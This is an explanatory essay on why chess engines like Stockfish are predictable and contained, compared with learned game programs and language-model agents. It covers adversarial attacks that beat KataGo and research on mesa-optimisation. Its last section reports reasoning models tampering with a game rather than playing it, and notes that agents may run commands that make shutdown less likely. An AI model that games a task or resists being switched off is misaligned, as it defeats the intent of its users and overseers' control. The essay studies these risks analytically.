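As a program gets better at a game, a person becomes less sure of its moves and more sure of the outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives this state of mind its name and uses a hypothetical player called RandomBlue to show that the two beliefs are separate. In each position, somebody writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities.

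By construction, that person's forecast of the next move is the same for both players. But the forecasts of the result are completely different, because RandomBlue will soon pick something terrible. The two also differ in what a surprising move means. Deep Blue plays a move $z$ only if its estimate of the value of $z$ is higher than for any other move $y$:

$$EU[z] > EU[y] \quad \text{for every } y \neq z$$

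If the engine plays $z$ and the move looked poor to the opponent, the opponent has probably missed something and should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, its random numbers have probably selected a bad move, and the opponent should feel encouraged.

Stockfish will beat a person. Its game against an equally strong engine from a balanced opening is just as easy to predict, because it will almost certainly be a draw. Stockfish's FAQ explains that testers can reduce the number of draws by starting games from positions that favour one side, so making the results uncertain takes deliberate effort.

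### Foreseeing the limits

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, asks whether people can hold all of a system's possible strategies in their minds. He says a novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but can be quite sure that it won't act outside the game, for example by reaching out and knocking the board over.

The novice can be as confident of this as a grandmaster, because both can rely on the list of legal moves, which a programmer can check in the code without being able to play well. A much stronger version of Stockfish would be no harder to predict in this respect.

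Yudkowsky also warns that a game-playing program could act outside its game. Within the game, a perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. He imagines one that turns its transistors into a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Every computer is part of the physical world, so the rules of a game alone don't guarantee that a program will stay within it.

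Stockfish's search can represent only chess moves, so the guarantee comes from the program rather than the rules of chess. Yudkowsky's scenario would be a concern for a system that could represent its own hardware and choose actions that affect it.

He also describes a stronger kind of surprise, in which a system wins by using facts that people don't know. An 11th-century builder who saw the design of an air conditioner would have no idea that it could cool a house. Stockfish can surprise grandmasters with a deep sacrifice, but they know all the rules that make it work, and they can usually follow the refutation of each defence once the engine has shown it.

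### Wiener and Samuel

People were already arguing about the dangers of unpredictable game programs in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM. It could review past games and adjust the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that the makers of such programs do not fully control them, because they may not foresee the programs' tactics or even their strategy.

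He conceded that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he worried that they might understand it too late. If a machine works much faster than its operators, they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. For example, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. In another example, a bottle factory runs for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

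Wiener's most serious case was a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons. It would have to train on war games, since nobody could give it enough experience of real nuclear war. If the scoring rules of those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program, replied in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his reply. He wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it appears to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or consider human will an illusion.

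Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In a letter written after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writing as an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines were dangerous only as an embodiment of people's own stupidity.

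Samuel's program was probably less impressive than either man's argument required. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls it a monumental achievement for its time but says it was never as good as its reputation. That reputation led people to believe wrongly that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

Stockfish is much better evidence, and it supports Wiener on originality. Its developers can't beat it, and they didn't program its moves one by one or choose its network's weights. They sometimes can't explain why a new network plays differently. Samuel could reply that they wrote the training program and the search, and that everything else follows from those. In that sense his claim is true of any program, but we can't tell from it whether people will like what the program does.

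Samuel was right about the engine's purpose and options. People defined winning, drawing and losing for Stockfish and limited its choices to legal moves, and it has never added an aim or option of its own.

Wiener's concern about speed hardly applies to Stockfish, because a chess engine waits for its opponent after each move and affects nothing in the meantime. The runaway order router at Knight Capital had learned nothing and its tactics were easy to understand, but it fits his description far better because it kept trading while people were still trying to work out what was wrong.

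The exchange also left out a kind of failure that turned out to be common, in which a chess engine has the right purpose and runs exactly as programmed but still gives a badly wrong evaluation of a position. Samuel allowed for malfunctions, and Wiener wrote about machines that competently pursue the wrong purpose.

### Fortresses and the horizon

Stockfish can misjudge fortresses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a forum post, shows one in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but no way to use them. White can offer the rooks, but Black doesn't have to take them and can simply move the king back and forth. A person who has just learned the game can see that White will never make progress, but Stockfish scored the position as clearly winning for White.

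The score changed only when the search could reach a draw under the 50-move rule. Suppose the search can reliably follow quiet play for 40 of the 100 plies that the rule requires. At first, every line it examines ends with White still far ahead in material and no draw, so the network gives White a high score. After 60 plies of shuffling pieces, the same search reaches the draw and the score collapses, even though Black's position on the board has not improved.

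Extra material usually wins chess games, so an evaluation that learned from ordinary positions will tend to reward it even in a fortress, where it is worth nothing. Wiener had noticed a similar problem in the checkers programs of 1960, which were clumsy at the end of the game because they kept valuing pieces as they had in the middle, even though pieces mattered less by then.

The poster had also once out-calculated the engine in a puzzle. One side was a couple of pawns up after ten moves, but the other could hold a draw with a fortress. Stockfish evaluated the line as a win and changed its evaluation to a draw only when the poster played through the moves.

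Commenters explained that the developers had not made fortresses a priority because such positions are rare. Code to recognise them would make the program more complicated and perhaps slower, and historically it hadn't won enough extra games on Fishtest, the testing system, to justify that. One commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without the fortress problem. Fishtest therefore selects for winning games, even if the engine still misjudges some positions.

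The refined search in Stockfish 18 judges fortresses better, so some older examples may no longer fool it.

The horizon effect is a more general version of the same problem. Imagine an engine that searches exactly 8 plies ahead and has a trapped bishop that it will lose on the eighth. If it sacrifices a pawn and the opponent has to respond, those two plies push the loss of the bishop to ply 10, beyond the search. The engine then compares losing a pawn with losing a bishop, and gives up the pawn. On its next move, the bishop is in trouble again, and the engine may give up another pawn, but it eventually loses the bishop as well.

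Stockfish searches much further than this, but it can still miss an outcome that is delayed long enough. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of AlphaZero, collected chess positions that are hard for engines. In one of them, White can force checkmate, but Black has many ways to delay it. Most engines struggle because they have to calculate all the delaying moves, whereas a person can see that none of them will help.

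Stockfish can also miss something well inside its horizon because it skips so many moves. Its FAQ measures this with the effective branching factor, which is

$$b = N^{1/d}$$

for a search that reaches depth $d$ after examining $N$ positions. For Stockfish 15.1, $b$ fell to about 1.5 at high depths. At depth 50, that means roughly 640 million positions. With 35 moves in each position, plain minimax would get less than 6 plies deep for the same number. This is an excellent bargain in most games, but Stockfish can overlook a short forced checkmate that plain minimax would have found at a much lower depth.

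People also misjudge endgames. One of SPEC's test positions comes from the 2018 world championship match, in which Magnus Carlsen blundered with his king and Fabiano Caruana missed the win. A blind spot doesn't show that a system is weak or safe. Stockfish beats everybody while misjudging positions that beginners understand, and the poster concluded that an AI system likewise wouldn't need to understand everything better than people to overpower them.

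### Testing Stockfish for contradictions

Anecdotes about fortresses show that Stockfish can be wrong but not how often, which is hard to measure because no person is good enough to mark its answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for contradictions instead. If an engine gives different scores to two positions that must have the same value, at least one score is wrong, and the error can be detected without knowing which score it is.

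They used four checks on Stockfish 15.1:

- **Recommended move:** the score should stay about the same after the engine's own best move.
- **Mirroring:** if White and Black swap positions and the turn passes to the other side, the score for the player to move shouldn't change.
- **Forced move:** if there is only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the score.
- **Rotation and reflection:** without pawns or castling, the board has no fixed direction, so turning or reflecting it shouldn't matter.

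The first three checks used 400,000 positions from master games. The last used 200,000 artificial positions with eight pieces each. Fluri and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from −1 (certain loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (certain win), and measured the difference between the two scores in each pair.

| Check | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 25.6% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.02% |
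| Mirroring | 25.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 11.1% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| Rotation and reflection | 7.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |

Stockfish was consistent most of the time, but in 4,400 of the 400,000 positions (1.1%), the score moved by more than half the distance between a draw and a win after Stockfish's own recommended move.

These figures probably overstate the contradictions an ordinary user would see. Stockfish searched only about 81,000 positions each time, a limit chosen to match the strength of Leela Chess Zero on a small search. Stockfish also treats a large enough advantage as a 100% chance of winning, which inflates the biggest differences. A longer search should reduce the contradictions, though perhaps less than one might hope. When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela eight times as much search, its contradictions fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

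They also tested Stockfish with its old handwritten evaluation, which the program still included at the time. It had fewer large contradictions than the network on all four checks, but to play at the same strength it had to search about 4.1 million positions, 50 times as many as the network. When they limited it to 81,000 positions, its results were about the same as the network's or worse. On rotations and reflections, 6.9% of its scores differed by more than 0.5, compared with 1.8% for the network. Using a formula that people could read did not prevent contradictions, and the extra search seems to have made more difference.

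Random testing can miss the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela with a genetic algorithm, which kept positions that produced large contradictions and altered them to look for larger ones. It found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. An opponent who looks for an engine's mistakes may therefore find more of them than one who just plays good moves.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

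Researchers tried this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo trained its neural network by playing against itself, and it uses the network to guide its search of possible moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go engine KataGo. The program played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights. Because it began by playing randomly, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

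The first attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker set up positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

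Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a much better attack. The new attacker let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's network misjudged these rings so badly that it often estimated its chance of winning at 99% until about one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. With 4,096 visits per move (roughly, the number of positions it looks at), KataGo is already far better than any human, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. The attacker won 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and 72% of 50 with 10 million. At 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

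The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo themselves. Predicting the result from the players' general strength would have given the wrong winner. Such predictions work only if nobody has found a situation that the stronger player always mishandles.

A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other strong Go programs.

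KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did. The delay is consistent with Wiener's view. The weakness is harder to reconcile with Samuel's account, because no programmer put it there and nothing had malfunctioned.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring attack in progress. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the attack.

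In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence over a longer period and tried two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which handles the whole board at once, to test whether the old design caused the weakness.

| Defence | How the new attack fared | KataGo's visits per move |
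|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Won 47% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Won 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Won 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Won 81% | 512 |
| Nine-round arms race | Won 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Won 78% | 65,536 |

The two arms-race results come from the same attacker, which used less than 5% as much computing as the defence. It had trouble against deeper searches, but the last attacker from the arms race itself still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Nearly all the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. The main exception got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

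The defences usually increased the computing power needed for an attack, and it took little computing power to protect KataGo against any one attacker that had stopped learning. But KataGo didn't learn the general idea, which an amateur can pick up from a short explanation, so a small change to the shape of the ring was enough to beat it again. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or letting the program update itself while an attacker is still learning.

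The second suggestion would make an engine somewhat less predictable. An engine that doesn't learn during play can lose to the same trick any number of times, and an attacker can practise on a private copy that behaves just like the original. Stockfish doesn't learn during play either. Fluri and colleagues tested its scores for single positions, so their results don't show whether a trained opponent could find a reliable way to beat it.

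If somebody did find such a blind spot in Stockfish, the engine would lose chess games. KataGo's failures also led only to lost games, because all it could do was place a stone or pass. Wang and colleagues point out that a similar blind spot in an automated trading system or a self-driving car could be disastrous. Limiting what a game program can do keeps its mistakes from causing much harm, but doesn't make them rare. People lose that protection when they connect an engine's judgement to something more important than a game.

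## Game programs whose planning is learned

KataGo belongs to a family of programs, some of which play chess, that learn much of what Stockfish's developers wrote by hand. Like Stockfish, they take a position and return a move, but people wrote less of their planning. If Stockfish is harmless because its search is handwritten, these programs should be more worrying.

### A network that guides the search

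The best-known of these programs is AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it no chess knowledge except the rules. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, used as a guess about which moves to examine, and a value, which estimates the game's result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

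AlphaZero uses both in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions one at a time:

1. Start from the position on the board and follow moves through the tree, always taking the move with the highest selection score.
2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, add it and run the network on it once.
3. Carry the value back along the path and update the average for each move on the way, remembering that what is good for one player is bad for the other.

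Each round of this search is called a simulation. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. In a match, it played the move it had tried most often during the search.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a simple form of the selection score for a move $a$ in a position $s$:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is the network's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum counts the tries for all moves in the position. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high probability and few tries, and the constant $c$ sets its size.

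Suppose the search has made 100 tries in a position with three moves. Values run from 0 to 1, and $c$ is 1.25.

| Move | Probability | Tries | Average value | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.106 | 0.656 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.52 | 0.144 | 0.664 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.208 | 0.608 |

The search tries B next, although A has the better average. If the new position at the end of that line is worth only 0.26, B's average drops to (25 × 0.52 + 0.26) / 26 = 0.51 and its selection score to 0.650. The search then tries A. If time ran out now, the program would play A, because it has tried A 70 times and B only 26.

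The search usually picks better moves than the network's first guess, so AlphaZero trains the network to imitate the search. After each game against itself, it adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the value the network predicted, $\pi_a$ is the share of tries that move $a$ received, and $p_a$ is the network's probability for it. If every try went to one move and the network had given it a probability of 0.1, the second term is 2.30. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69. A better network then makes the next search better, which provides better targets.

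AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. It then beat Stockfish 8, which still used a handwritten evaluation, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The match gave each side a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't benefit from its rules for managing time. But AlphaZero searched only 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million.

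Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging position evaluations helped. A neural network sometimes gets a position badly wrong, and minimax can carry that error back to the current position. Averaging over a thousand positions reduces the error's effect to a thousandth.

Leela Chess Zero, whose scores help to train Stockfish's network, is an open-source engine built on the same idea. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a rating list from April 2026 that put Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. But *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leela has won major computer tournaments against Stockfish with a newer network design, which added more than 100 Elo points.

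AlphaZero and Leela don't use alpha-beta search, but people still wrote their tree search and the chess rules it uses. These two examples therefore aren't enough to settle the question about handwritten search.

### A learned model of the game

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned a substitute for the rules. In AlphaZero, ordinary code works out the legal moves at every point in the tree, the position after each move, and whether the game is over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced this code with three learned functions:

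- one turns the recent positions into a set of numbers called a hidden state;
- one takes a hidden state and a move, and produces the next hidden state;
- one gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state.

MuZero's tree search runs on hidden states and uses the actual chessboard only for the first position. In training, MuZero follows five moves of a recorded game using hidden states and compares its predictions with the search results and the game's outcome. A hidden state doesn't have to match a real position as long as it leads to good predictions.

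MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set records across 57 Atari video games. In Go, it benefited from ten seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second.

MuZero lacks one of Stockfish's safeguards, which is to check that every move in a line is legal. MuZero filters out illegal moves only in the actual board position, so deeper in the tree its search could consider an illegal move or continue after checkmate. In practice, the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

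So a plan inside MuZero may not be a possible game of chess, and people can't easily check by reading the hidden states. But an impossible plan affects the world only by changing which legal move the program plays, so the worst result is a bad move. A filter on the final move, like Stockfish's, would be enough to contain MuZero, even without the checks Stockfish makes deeper in its search.

### Chess without search

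Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the search tree altogether. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's scores, using positions from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. This would have taken one copy of the engine about 24 years.

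The largest network had 270 million weights. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It doesn't examine the opponent's possible replies.

This program reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this rating, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, of which only 1.33% began from a position in its training data.

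Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons. People tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

A separate tournament between programs shows how much search still adds:

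| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's scores | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero, choosing by value | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, choosing by value | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2711 |

AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move in the right-hand column.

The transformer had trouble finishing games. It rates a checkmate in three moves and one in five as equally good, and it doesn't store a plan from one move to the next, so it can switch between winning plans until the game is drawn. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked almost certain to win. Ordinary search therefore contributed a little to the program's rating, but only in positions that were already won.

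### Look-ahead inside the network

A program with no search code may still look ahead, because training can produce something similar to search inside its network. The most detailed evidence comes from Leela's network running without search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network uses information about moves up to seven plies ahead, though only weakly at that distance, and that it takes alternative lines into account. The earlier *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) covered only the third ply of a single line.

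The experiments use puzzles with one winning line. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so researchers can check whether the numbers for h4 affect its choice of move before any rook has gone there. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't, and ran three kinds of test.

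- They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. When they did this in a late-middle layer for the square where the third ply lands, the effect was typically enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most important of the unrelated squares would have cut it only to about 37%.
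- They found a component that often passes information from that square back to the square where the first ply lands. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- They trained a simple program to read the third ply from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

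Cruz extended the method to longer puzzles and to 609 positions with two roughly equal lines. Disturbing the squares in one line made the network more likely to choose the other, as expected if it were comparing them. Cruz concedes that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The puzzles are also unusually tactical, and a network may rely much less on look-ahead in a quiet position.

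Leela's network may not choose the right move even when look-ahead finds it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the solution ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the final one, although the usual signs of look-ahead were still there. The right move was often a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move.

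Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe chess, such as protecting the king. They pushed the network's internal numbers away from that preference, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. A newer Leela network has a similar weakness. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position with a checkmate in one move. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, apparently because it put too much weight on defence.

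Researchers have found stronger signs of planning in networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had no planning code but formed plans internally. Changing those plans changed what it did. Its method resembled a search working forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets at the same time. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a Sokoban network failed on an oversized level because its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers strengthened the relevant weights, the plan reached further and the network solved the level.

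### The worry about learned optimisation

Some AI safety researchers worried about this kind of planning before anyone found it in these games. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and that this search might settle on a network that runs a search of its own. They call the training process the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser.

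Every trained network is optimised for something, but it does not necessarily pursue a goal. Stockfish's NNUE network was optimised to predict scores, and probably just computes them. If a network does search for something, the objective it searches for may differ from the one its developers used in training. Training compares only the network's outputs with the targets, so it cannot distinguish between two internal objectives that produce the same outputs in training.

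A chess network's internal search might have the goal of leaving the enemy king with no legal move. This would usually help the network win, but in some positions it would lead to stalemate, which is a draw. Stalemates are common enough that training would probably correct this mistake, but a goal that differed from winning only in very rare positions could survive.

The late-layer preference for safe chess in Leela's network resembles such a mismatch. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the failed puzzles to see which moves it would have taught the network. On average, the search spent 93.1% of its tries on the right move, so the training objective was sound and the network had departed from it. They think the preference makes sense in ordinary games and carries over to unusual positions where it doesn't. This is a learned bias that nobody would discover by reading the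 training code, but they don't show that the network is searching for safety as a goal.

A chess network that learned a strange objective could act on it only through chess. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied receives the location of each piece and a few facts such as castling rights. It produces a score for each possible move, along with estimated chances of a win, draw or loss. The program then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. A network with a strange objective could throw away its queen, drag out games or give a misleading estimate of who is ahead, but it could not choose to send a message.

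The network is also unlikely to develop an objective about the computer or its users, because it receives no information about either and wouldn't need any to predict moves and results. Evidence of look-ahead in Leela's network therefore supports only the claim that it represents future chess positions.

The remaining route is through side effects, such as AlphaZero learning to use up the computer's memory. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, and each added at most one position to the search tree, so its network could make the tree lopsided but not much bigger.

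Jenner and colleagues suggest using networks like Leela's to study learned optimisation in a toy setting. These networks are suitable because they are complex enough to develop look-ahead, and if a learned objective went wrong, the only harm would be lost chess games.

### What the comparison rules out

Taken together, these programs show what happens when developers keep the game the same and replace handwritten planning with learning.

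| Program | Search | Model of the game | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Handwritten alpha-beta | Handwritten rules | Legal moves |
| AlphaZero and Leela | Handwritten tree search, guided by a network | Handwritten rules | Legal moves |
| MuZero | Handwritten tree search, guided by a network | Learned | Legal moves |
| Leela's network alone | None, but some learned look-ahead | Partly learned | Legal moves |
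| Transformer trained on Stockfish's scores | None, apart from help in won positions | Unknown | Legal moves |

Researchers don't treat any of these programs as a loss-of-control risk, even though nobody wrote or fully understands the process that chooses moves for the programs in the last two rows. This suggests that handwritten search isn't what makes Stockfish safe.

Ruoss and colleagues give two reasons for not worrying about a network trained to copy Stockfish. They write that concerns about the effects of large transformers "do not apply to closed domains, such as chess". They also argue that such a network is unlikely to become much better than Stockfish, so it won't suddenly gain unknown abilities.

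The second reason doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which learned without a teacher and surpassed the Stockfish of its day after four hours of training. AlphaZero developed abilities that nobody had built into it, but all of them were at chess. The first reason, that chess is a closed domain, applies to every program in the table.

Weak play can't explain why these programs aren't treated as a loss-of-control risk either. The searchless programs are weaker than Stockfish, but one plays at grandmaster level against people, and Leela with tree search has beaten Stockfish in tournaments.

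Changing the objective doesn't seem to matter much, as long as it still concerns chess moves. Monroe and colleagues used the same design for Maia-3, a network that predicts what a person of a given rating would play, mistakes included. It predicts the correct move 57.1% of the time. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that when the user raises the rating in a Maia network, deeper layers become more important for spotting knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The user can change the network's skill and style, but it still chooses only among chess moves.

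A general training method can produce a program that does only one task. Silver and colleagues used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that learned chess cannot play Go.

All the chess programs in the table still receive only chess positions, learn only from chess and choose only legal moves. Like Stockfish, they have all three limits, so they can't show which one matters most.

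## How a language-model agent differs, part by part

Language models can play chess too, but unlike the game programs, they learned from text on almost every subject. A language-model agent therefore has a much wider world model than Stockfish. The program that runs the agent determines how wide its action set is.

### How text becomes action

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the text so far, calculates a score $z_i$ for every token it knows, and turns the scores into probabilities:

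$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one with a probability of 73% at $T = 1$ and 97% at $T = 0.3$. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) usually used $T = 0.3$ when they tested more than 50 models at chess in *LLM CHESS*.

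Some models, called reasoning models, have extra training in working through a problem in writing before they answer. They generate this reasoning like any other text, and the tokens that follow depend on it.

The text has no effect until another program reads it. In LLM CHESS, a turn goes like this:

1. The program sends the model instructions in words and offers it three commands: `get_current_board`, `get_legal_moves` and `make_move`.
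2. The model generates some text, and the program looks for one of the commands in it.
3. If it finds `get_legal_moves`, for example, it works out the list and adds it to the conversation as more text.
4. The model continues from the longer text. When it produces `make_move e7e5`, the program moves the pawn and ends the turn.

Engineers call these commands tool calls. Epoch AI, a research group, has a chess test with one tool, which accepts a four-character move and then ends the conversation.

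Like Stockfish, the model never moves a piece itself. In LLM CHESS, the program accepts only legal moves and two requests for information. If a model filled a page with plans to take over the internet, the program would count it as a failed attempt to choose an action, and after three failed attempts the model would lose. Planning in free-form language therefore doesn't by itself give a system a wide range of actions. But people may read the text, and it could mislead them.

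Many agents have a much more powerful tool, a command line, which accepts any instruction that the computer will run.

### One task, two systems

Suppose someone asks both systems to win a chess game. Stockfish can only look for good moves. An agent at a command line can also access the files and running programs that make up the game, unless someone has blocked that access.

The instruction doesn't specify that the agent should win by playing chess, and nothing in the setup enforces this, though most people would take it for granted. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports a Palisade Research study in which some reasoning models set against Stockfish tampered with the game instead of playing it. Stockfish could not have done the same, even if it were losing.

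This wider reach is often useful. Downing (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got through the first area of the online game in 40 minutes without dying. It found its way by reading network data and database files instead of looking at the screen. That was harmless on a private server, but the same method might count as cheating in a competition.

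| Part | Stockfish | Agent at a command line | What the difference means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action set | Legal moves | Any text, including any command the computer accepts | Nobody can check all the agent's possible actions in advance. |
| World model | The pieces and the rules of chess | Learned knowledge of most subjects, including computers and people | The agent can take account of its files, its users and its off switch. |
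| Objective | A score for each position | Instructions in words, which a trained model interprets | The model has to fill in whatever the instructions leave out. |
| Memory | Stored positions and statistics on moves | The conversation so far and any files it can write | An agent can leave notes that affect a later run. |
| Learning | No change to its weights during play | Usually no change to its weights, but it responds to what it reads | A web page or an error message can change its plan halfway through a task. |
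| Means of stopping | `stop`, `quit` or ending the process | Ending the process, and anything it has started elsewhere | Programs that the agent has launched may keep running after the model stops. |

Developers try to train models to fill gaps in their instructions sensibly. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* says the model uses context to fill routine gaps and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it carries on with reasonable assumptions but waits before "consequential decisions". The model has to judge which decisions are consequential. A company can also restrict the account an agent runs under, and this limit holds even when the model judges poorly.

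People can stop an agent by ending the program that runs it. They can also send it a message to change course, but that works only if the model responds as intended. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated such messages as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, and that Astra handles these messages better.

Unlike Stockfish, a language-model agent can represent the possibility that someone will switch it off, and some of the commands it can run might make that less likely. Whether it would run them depends on its objective.

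### How well language models play chess

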